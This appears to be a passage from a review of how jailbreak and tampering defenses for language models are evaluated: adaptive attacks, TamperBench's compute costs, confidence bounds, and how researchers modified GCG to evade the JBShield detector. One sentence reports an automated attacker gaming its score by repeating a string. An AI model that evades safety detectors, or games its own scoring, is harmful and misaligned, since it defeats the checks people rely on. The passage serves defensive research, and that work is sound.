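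Evaluators can keep some attacks private or replace them regularly, as makers of capability benchmarks have begun to do with test questions. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of a related problem in 60 widely used capability benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart. Outsiders can't check whether an evaluator ran private attacks well, which is a serious drawback because weak attacks caused many of the mistaken robustness claims.

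Thorough testing also takes a lot of computation or expert time. TamperBench's main experiment uses 40 settings for each of eight fine-tuning attacks on 21 models, a total of 6,720 training runs. Adaptive attacks sometimes need less computation, but they take more of an expert's time because someone has to understand the defense and design a suitable way to score progress. An automated attacker may exploit that score. While attacking one defense, Nasr and colleagues' program learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score but was not evidence about the defense. They therefore checked all their reported attacks by hand.

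Adapting the attack to each defense also makes defenses harder to compare. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense, and they caution that the resulting success rates aren't necessarily comparable. An evaluation can use a common set of attacks to rank defenses, then use an adaptive attack to test whether the top-ranked one is robust. Using only the common set favors defenses that work well against those particular attacks.

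Even an extensive evaluation can't prove that a defense works. If an attack fails on all of 100 independently chosen requests, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true success rate on such requests is below about 3%. That bound doesn't apply to any other attack, even a small variation on the same one. Nasr and colleagues therefore describe the purpose of an evaluation as trying as hard as possible to break the defense and failing.

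It also matters who tests a defense. JBShield's developers measured a 0% attack success rate even after modifying GCG to work against the two concepts that their detector uses, but Derya and Sunar found a better modification. They then built a replacement detector and attacked it with full knowledge of its design. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. That is a stronger test than most defenses in this literature have faced, but the developers still ran it themselves, as JBShield's did. Nasr and colleagues recommend that academic researchers first try to break their own defenses by hand, then release the code and a simple way to query the system so that others can try.
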